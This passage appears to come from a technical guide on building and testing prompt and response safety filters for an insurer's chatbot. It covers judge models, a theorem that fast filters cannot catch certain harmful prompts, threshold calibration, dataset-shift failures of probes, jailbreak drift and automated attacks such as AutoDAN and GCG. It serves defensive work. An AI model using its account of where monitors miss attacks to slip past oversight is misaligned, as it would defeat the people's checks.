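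A smaller judge may also do worse on long inputs. In Google's tests, the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite nearly matched Gemini 2.5 Flash on short cyberattack requests but caught less than half as many in very long prompts. The insurer would have missed this difference if it had tested only short chat messages before letting policyholders upload whole claim files.

For specialist subjects, what the guard's developer trained it to detect can matter more than size. The Qwen Team built a Chinese test set on politically sensitive topics, which its policy covers and many other policies don't. Qwen3Guard-0.6B scored 84.3 and the 8B version 88.6, while ShieldGemma-27B scored 15.3. Most of the gap between Qwen3Guard and ShieldGemma probably comes from policy rather than understanding. Similarly, a large general guard that does well on violence may not cover insurance fraud.

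Specialist vocabulary can cause false flags too. Questions about committing arson and questions about investigating a fire share terms such as "accelerant", so HaloGuard's developers trained the guard on pairs of prompts with the same vocabulary but different intent. An insurer that handles fire claims would need similar pairs in its tests, whatever the size of its proxy.

If a prompt is in a language, length range or subject that the insurer hasn't tested, the filter could send it straight to a larger judge. Relying on the small judge's confidence is riskier, since that confidence can be high even when the judge has misread the text.

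### A theoretical limit on fast filters

Some gaps between a fast filter and a slower model can't be closed by any amount of training. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove this under four conditions:

- The filter runs much faster than the serving model. It may have been able to query the model during training, but in use it can't read the model's weights.
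- The filter must let nearly all harmless prompts through, since otherwise it could simply block everything.
- The harmless prompts are varied, so the filter can't memorise a short list of them.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, even for someone with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers have proposed several, whose security rests on unproven assumptions.

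The theorem is that for any such source of harmless prompts, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts for which no fast filter can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. A fast filter's recall on those harmful prompts is then practically equal to its false-positive rate, so if it flags 0.5% of the harmless prompts, it catches about 0.5% of the harmful ones.

A small proxy in front of a frontier model meets the speed condition. But the theorem shows only that a model with this weakness can exist, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. They argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them, citing a 2016 attack that took more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts. The insurer therefore has good reason not to promise that its filter will catch everything.

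The theorem doesn't reveal how often a real filter fails, because that depends on which prompts people send. Suppose a filter has recall *R* on ordinary harmful prompts and a false-positive rate *F*, and a share *q* of all harmful prompts is of the undetectable kind. Its overall recall is

(1 − q)R + qF

If *R* is 90% and *F* is 0.5%, overall recall is 89.9% when *q* is 0.1% and 45% when *q* is 50%. The theorem is compatible with both values of *q*, and with *q* being zero for the insurer's chatbot.

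The theorem also doesn't help choose between two small proxies. Models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters are both much faster than a frontier model, and the theorem gives no reason to expect either to be better at detecting ordinary harmful requests. It also doesn't imply that a filter as slow as the serving model would catch everything. Ball and colleagues extend the result to more powerful prompt filters, though in those cases the serving model cooperates with malicious users. They also prove a related limit for filters that check answers, which holds even when the filter runs for longer than the model.

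Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. The theorems do rule out a guarantee that would hold for every possible model. But an outside filter can be useful without that guarantee, since one that catches 85% of the harmful prompts a service actually receives prevents a lot of harm.

### What a larger judge costs

Suppose the insurer is choosing between a judge with 1 billion parameters and one with 8 billion for a chatbot whose serving model has 400 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. Each model performs about two operations per parameter per token. The judge processes 1,000 tokens per prompt, mostly the insurer's policy, and answers in one word. The chatbot also processes 1,000 tokens, including its answer.

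The recall figures in this table are invented. The insurer has set both judges to flag 0.5% of harmless prompts, and 1,000 of its million prompts are harmful:

| | 1B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per prompt | 2 trillion | 16 trillion |
| Compared with the chatbot's 800 trillion | 0.25% | 2% |
| Recall | 80% | 85% |
| Harmful prompts caught | 800 | 850 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 4,995 | 4,995 |

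Across one million prompts, the 8B judge uses as much extra computation as 17,500 chatbot answers. It catches 50 more harmful prompts, so each additional catch takes as much computation as 350 answers. If an answer costs one cent to compute, each additional catch costs $3.50. The insurer would probably pay this to stop a request for help with self-harm, but perhaps not mild rudeness.

The actual bill may differ less than these figures suggest, because the insurer pays for a server whether or not it is busy. Qwen3Guard-8B took 0.19 seconds per prompt in BELLS-O, so a million prompts would keep a server busy for about 53 of the roughly 720 hours in a month. A 1B judge would leave the server idle for even longer. It would need less memory, but the insurer would probably still need a graphics processor. According to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety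 Classification* (2026), guards with 1 to 9 billion parameters take on the order of seconds per check on an ordinary processor.

At 100 million prompts a month, the 8B judge would need more than seven such servers running around the clock if each handled one prompt at a time. The insurer could instead run the 1B judge on every prompt and send only the highest-scoring 5% to the 8B judge. This would average 2 + 0.05 × 16 = 2.8 trillion operations per prompt, about a sixth of what the 8B judge needs alone. OpenAI similarly uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content its internal safety model should assess. The insurer should first check how many harmful prompts fall outside that 5%, because the 8B judge would never assess them.

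## Setting the threshold, testing the filter and keeping it current

Once the insurer has a proxy that scores prompts, it has to choose a threshold and find out what error rates to expect. The order of the steps matters, because a filter usually looks better than it is on prompts that helped to build or tune it:

1. Collect prompts from the service itself and take out the harmful ones.
2. Decide what false-positive rate the service can tolerate, before seeing any filter's results.
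3. Set each filter's threshold on one part of the harmless prompts, and check its false-positive rate on another part.
4. Measure recall on kinds of harmful prompt that the training data did not include.
5. Compare the candidate filters on the same prompts, each at its own threshold.

### Setting the threshold on real traffic

Suppose the insurer draws 10,000 recent prompts at random. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, the sample contains about ten harmful ones, probably with some of the highest scores. Leaving them in would raise the threshold and lower recall. Staff can find most of them by reading the 100 or so highest-scoring prompts. They don't need to read the rest, because a harmful prompt with a low score hardly affects the threshold.

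If the service receives a million prompts in a month and reviewers can check 5,000 false flags that month, the tolerable false-positive rate is 0.5%. The insurer then sets the threshold at the 51st-highest score among the 10,000 harmless prompts, so that 50 score above it. The true false-positive rate at that threshold is probably between 0.4% and 0.7% (a 95% interval). With only 1,000 harmless prompts, the interval would be 0.2% to 1.2%.

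The insurer should therefore check the rate on fresh harmless prompts. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that the filter flags none of *n* prompts is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true false-positive rate is 0.1%, the chance of seeing no false positives in 3,000 harmless prompts is about 5%. Seeing none therefore supports a rate below about 0.1% at 95% confidence. This limit is roughly 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of harmless prompts tested. One false positive in 3,000 would raise the limit to 0.16%, and two would raise it to 0.21%.

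Even if the filter flags none of the 3,000 prompts, it could still produce almost 1,000 false flags per million. A filter set to flag 0.5% should flag about 15 of the 3,000, so if it flags none, the threshold is probably too high and the filter is missing harmful prompts it could have caught.

The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. Three thousand prompts from 100 policyholders, or from one web form that fills in most of the text, contain less information than 3,000 independent prompts. Near-copies can also end up in both the training and test data. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) avoided this in a set of multi-turn jailbreaks by keeping all examples with the same goal in the same split. They chose thresholds on one split and used another only for the final test.

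### Why ordinary test splits mislead

Researchers often pool several public datasets, shuffle them, train on most of the prompts and test on the rest. But each dataset has its own style, and many contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a classifier can do well on such a test by recognising which dataset a prompt came from.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven models, using one harmful dataset and one harmless one each time. On other prompts from the same two datasets, the probes were more than 98% accurate. A Naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, was more than 95% accurate in most of the same tests. The probes then met datasets they had not seen. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

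| Harmful training set | Accuracy on familiar data | HarmBench prompts caught | AdvBench prompts caught | Harmless Dolly prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 7.5% | 15.2% | 5.8% |

The probe in the second row flagged harmful HarmBench prompts hardly more often than harmless Dolly ones. It may have learned to tell questions from instructions, because its harmful training examples were questions and its harmless ones were mostly instructions.

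Another of the team's experiments supports this kind of explanation. GPT-4o rewrote harmful prompts to make them harmless but kept their sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified between 63% and 92% of the rewritten prompts as harmful.

When the team asked three of the models directly for a verdict, each classified at least 96% of the HarmBench and AdvBench prompts correctly. The models could recognise the harm, but probes trained on two datasets had not learned to use that ability. But two datasets is an extreme case, and more varied training data should help.

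*When Benchmarks Lie*, by Max Fomin of the security vendor Zenity, tested probes trained on many datasets at once, using a collection of 18 datasets and 105,000 prompts. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the builder trains a probe on all the datasets except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 with an ordinary split and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out. The gap was 8 to 16 points across four models and was largest for the two small Qwen models.

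Part of this gap may not matter to a builder who sets the threshold on local traffic. Fomin pooled scores from classifiers trained on different data, and the classifiers' scales may not match. If one classifier gives higher scores to all prompts, the pooled AUROC falls even though that classifier ranks prompts well. A new threshold would correct for the difference.

The Llama probe also wrongly flagged more harmless text when its training data contained nothing similar. It flagged 0.8% of ordinary business emails from Enron in the test set when it had trained on other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it had not, although the two figures come from different samples. An insurer that trained only on public datasets could likewise find its probe flagging many harmless letters from policyholders.

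Fomin tried seven standard ways of making a classifier less dependent on particular datasets, and none closed the gap. The insurer can at least measure the problem, for example by holding out all the fraud requests in one round, all the role-play prompts in another, and everything written by one member of staff in a third. It should report each result separately, because an average can hide a kind of prompt that the filter almost always misses. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) also reports its unfamiliar test sets separately, and one of them mixes attacks with harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

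### A prompt that helps probes with unfamiliar attacks

In October 2026, Fomin and a Zenity colleague published a partial remedy. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, add a short instruction after the user's prompt, asking the model to classify the prompt as malicious or benign. The probe then reads the activations at the end of that instruction. They tested this on 13 benchmarks and three model families, again leaving out one dataset at a time. The table shows averages over the nine benchmarks that contain attacks:

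| Model | AUROC without instruction | AUROC with it | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate without instruction | Recall with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.897 | 0.936 | 31% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.917 | 0.949 | 18% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.942 | 0.947 | 30% | 35% |

AUROC rose by up to about 4 points, but changed little for Qwen. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" raised Llama's AUROC almost as much, but lowered recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 8 points. A builder who chose an instruction by AUROC alone could therefore have picked the wrong one.

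The gains in recall are worth having, but even at the best result, the filter would miss about half the attacks from an unfamiliar dataset and falsely flag 10,000 of every million harmless prompts. David and Fomin don't claim to have closed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar data. They work for a company with a commercial interest in detectors like these, so an independent replication would be useful.

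The method is easy to use with a proxy. The insurer can just add the instruction to the text it gives the proxy, since no user reads the proxy's output. On a serving model, the software has to remove the instruction before the model answers the user.

### Comparing two filters on the same prompts

Suppose the insurer uses an 8-billion-parameter judge and wants to know whether a 1-billion-parameter one would do. It sets both to flag 0.5% of harmless prompts and decides in advance that it can accept a loss of two percentage points in recall. It then runs both on 2,000 harmful prompts of kinds that neither judge was trained on, with these invented results:

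| | Small judge flags | Small judge misses |
|---|---|---|
| Large judge flags | 1,600 | 90 |
| Large judge misses | 80 | 230 |

The large judge catches 1,690 prompts (84.5%) and the small one catches 1,680 (84.0%). The gap comes entirely from the 170 prompts on which they disagree. With *b* for the prompts that only the large judge catches, *c* for those that only the small one catches, and *n* for the total, the gap and its standard error are

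gap = (b − c) / n

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Here the gap is 0.5 points and the standard error is 0.65. At 95% confidence, the small judge's recall is at most 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.65 = 1.6 points lower. This is within the two-point margin, so the small judge passes.

Without the counts of disagreements, the insurer would have to treat the two recall figures as if they came from separate sets of prompts. The limit would then be 2.4 points, and the small judge would fail. It would also fail with only 500 prompts and the same proportions, because the limit would be 2.6 points.

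Comparing two filters on the same prompts is unfair if only one has trained on examples from the prompts' source. Qiu and Li's detector beat Llama Guard 3 by 0.17 to 0.31 in AUROC on four benchmarks, but they had trained it on other examples from each benchmark, and Llama Guard had no such training. Choosing the best of many filters also favors those that scored well by luck. If the insurer tests ten filters, it should measure the winner's recall again on harmful prompts it has set aside.

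### When the prompts change

A filter that passes these tests can still get worse as people write new kinds of prompts. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the first month and tested it on the rest. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

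Retraining every week prevented most of this decline. The team tried it with human labels and with self-labelling, in which the current detector labels the week's prompts and the team uses those labels to train the next version:

| Detector | Recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly with human labels | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly with its own labels | 99.7% |

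Self-labelling worked less well when the detector started with a week of human labels instead of a month. At a 0.3% false-positive rate, recall was 97.3% with self-labelling and 99.8% with weekly human labels. Self-labelling also failed for a classifier trained on top of a frozen language model, as a probe is. At a 1% false-positive rate, it lowered that classifier's recall from 96.4% to 95.6%, while human labels raised it to 99.9%.

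The data suited self-labelling unusually well. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 templates, so much of each week's material would have been familiar. Jailbreaks also made up about 17% of the prompts. If only one prompt in a thousand were harmful, a filter with 85% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate would correctly label 850 prompts per million as harmful and mislabel 4,995 others. About 85% of the examples labelled harmful for the next round of training would then be harmless.

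The insurer should therefore retrain with human labels. Reviewers who check flagged prompts produce many of these labels anyway, so retraining once a month might take little extra work. Each new version needs a new threshold, because retraining can shift the scores. The insurer should also test the new version on old harmful prompts as well as recent ones, in case it has got worse at catching the old ones.

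Even weekly retraining helps only with gradual change. Piet and colleagues tested the retrained detector on AutoDAN and GCG, two automated attacks that were absent from the data. Of the prompts that had drawn harmful responses, it caught 10% for AutoDAN and 14% for GCG.

### When the serving model changes

If a supplier quietly replaces the chatbot's model, most proxy filters go on giving exactly the same verdicts, because they don't use the serving model. The filter's logs won't show the change unless users start writing different prompts. The protection it gives may still change, depending on the type of filter:

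| What the filter uses | Its verdicts after the change | What may get worse |
|---|---|---|
| A judge's verdict, or a probe trained on the insurer's policy | Same | More of the prompts it misses may get harmful answers |
| The proxy's leaning towards refusal | Same | More of its flags may fall on prompts the new model would refuse anyway |
| The proxy's draft responses | Same | The drafts may be a poorer guide to the new model's answers |
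| The proxy's attempt to repeat the prompt | Same | Protection may fall if the new model is less capable than the proxy |
| The serving model's refusals of altered prompts | May change at once | A model that refuses more often may cause more false flags |
| A classifier trained on the old model's misbehaviour | Same | Its training labels describe a model no longer in use |

To detect a change, the insurer can send the chatbot a fixed set of prompts on a schedule and compare the responses with earlier ones. In the 23-day monitoring study by Chauvin and colleagues, five very short prompts, each sent three times, were enough for one check. Running that check hourly would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year. But the insurer may not have the access to its chatbot that this method requires.

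Longer questions with short, checkable answers are an alternative. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) distinguishes models by their answers to competition maths problems, science questions, questions about events from 2021 to 2025, and geography puzzles. An insurance chatbot might decline to answer these, so the insurer could use premium calculations and questions about insurance policies instead. The insurer should also include plainly worded requests close to the limit of what the chatbot is allowed to answer, because changes in what it refuses matter most for safety.

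Suppose the insurer sends 200 such requests and compares the results with last month's. The chatbot now answers 12 that it used to refuse and refuses 2 that it used to answer. If nothing had changed, random switches would be equally likely in both directions, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1.3% of the time.

That is fairly strong evidence from a single test. But an insurer that ran the test weekly and treated every result this unlikely as a change would get a false alarm about once every 18 months. It should repeat the test and compare the new result with a different earlier month before acting. Chauvin and colleagues similarly counted only changes that lasted at least four days.

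A confirmed change can have a cause other than a new model. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's responses, went unnoticed for weeks and, at their worst, affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests. Whatever the cause of a confirmed change, the insurer should check more of the chatbot's answers and retest any part of its filter that depends on how the chatbot behaves.

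### Checks that work with any serving model

The most direct extra protection is to check the chatbot's answers before users see them. A guard model can do this no matter which model wrote them, and it can catch harm that no prompt filter could detect, as with the question about cleaning products.

Suppose the prompt filter misses 150 of 1,000 harmful prompts and the chatbot gives harmful answers to 50 of those. If the response check catches 80% of the harmful answers, 10 would reach users. The real number might be higher, because the subtle cases that get past the filter may also be harder for the response check to catch.

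Response checks also flag some harmless answers. Piet and colleagues chose OpenAI's moderation tool partly because its false-positive rate, 1.14%, was the lowest of the tools they tried. At that rate, the insurer would block more than 11,000 of every million harmless answers. It needs to use its own traffic to set the threshold for answers, as it does for prompts.

Checking answers can also reveal new attacks. Piet and colleagues built a second detector that takes prompts that drew harmful answers and tests on a small separate model whether the same wording draws harmful answers to other requests. The detector caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the successful GCG ones, far more than the retrained prompt filter did. It works only after the serving model has answered, so the team suggests using it to alert human analysts.

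The insurer can set two thresholds to handle doubtful prompts. The filter passes prompts below the lower one, blocks those above the upper one and sends the rest to a stronger judge, much as Anthropic's cascade sends only some conversations to its second classifier. If the filter sends 2% of harmless prompts to the judge and the judge clears 90% of those, the judge blocks 0.2% of all harmless prompts. The insurer should measure recall and false flags for the two stages together.

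The wording of the judge's instruction also needs testing. Fomin tried four wordings with Llama-3.1-8B as a judge of hidden instructions. One caught 11% of the attacks with a false-positive rate of 1.4%, and another caught 93% with a false-positive rate of 18.9%.

Human reviewers can find mistakes that all the automatic checks share, but reading a random sample of passed prompts is an inefficient way to look for them. If 150 harmful prompts get through in a million, a random sample of 1,000 will usually contain none. Even finding none in a sample of 3,000 would only show that fewer than about one in a thousand passed prompts is harmful, and the insurer's traffic could be below that rate without a filter.

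Reviewers should therefore concentrate on prompts that scored just below the threshold. If 100 of the 150 missed prompts are among the 10,000 highest-scoring ones that passed, a random sample of 500 from that group will contain about five. Multiplying the number found by 20 estimates the misses in the whole group. The insurer still needs a small random sample of the other prompts that passed, since a new kind of harmful prompt may get a very low score.
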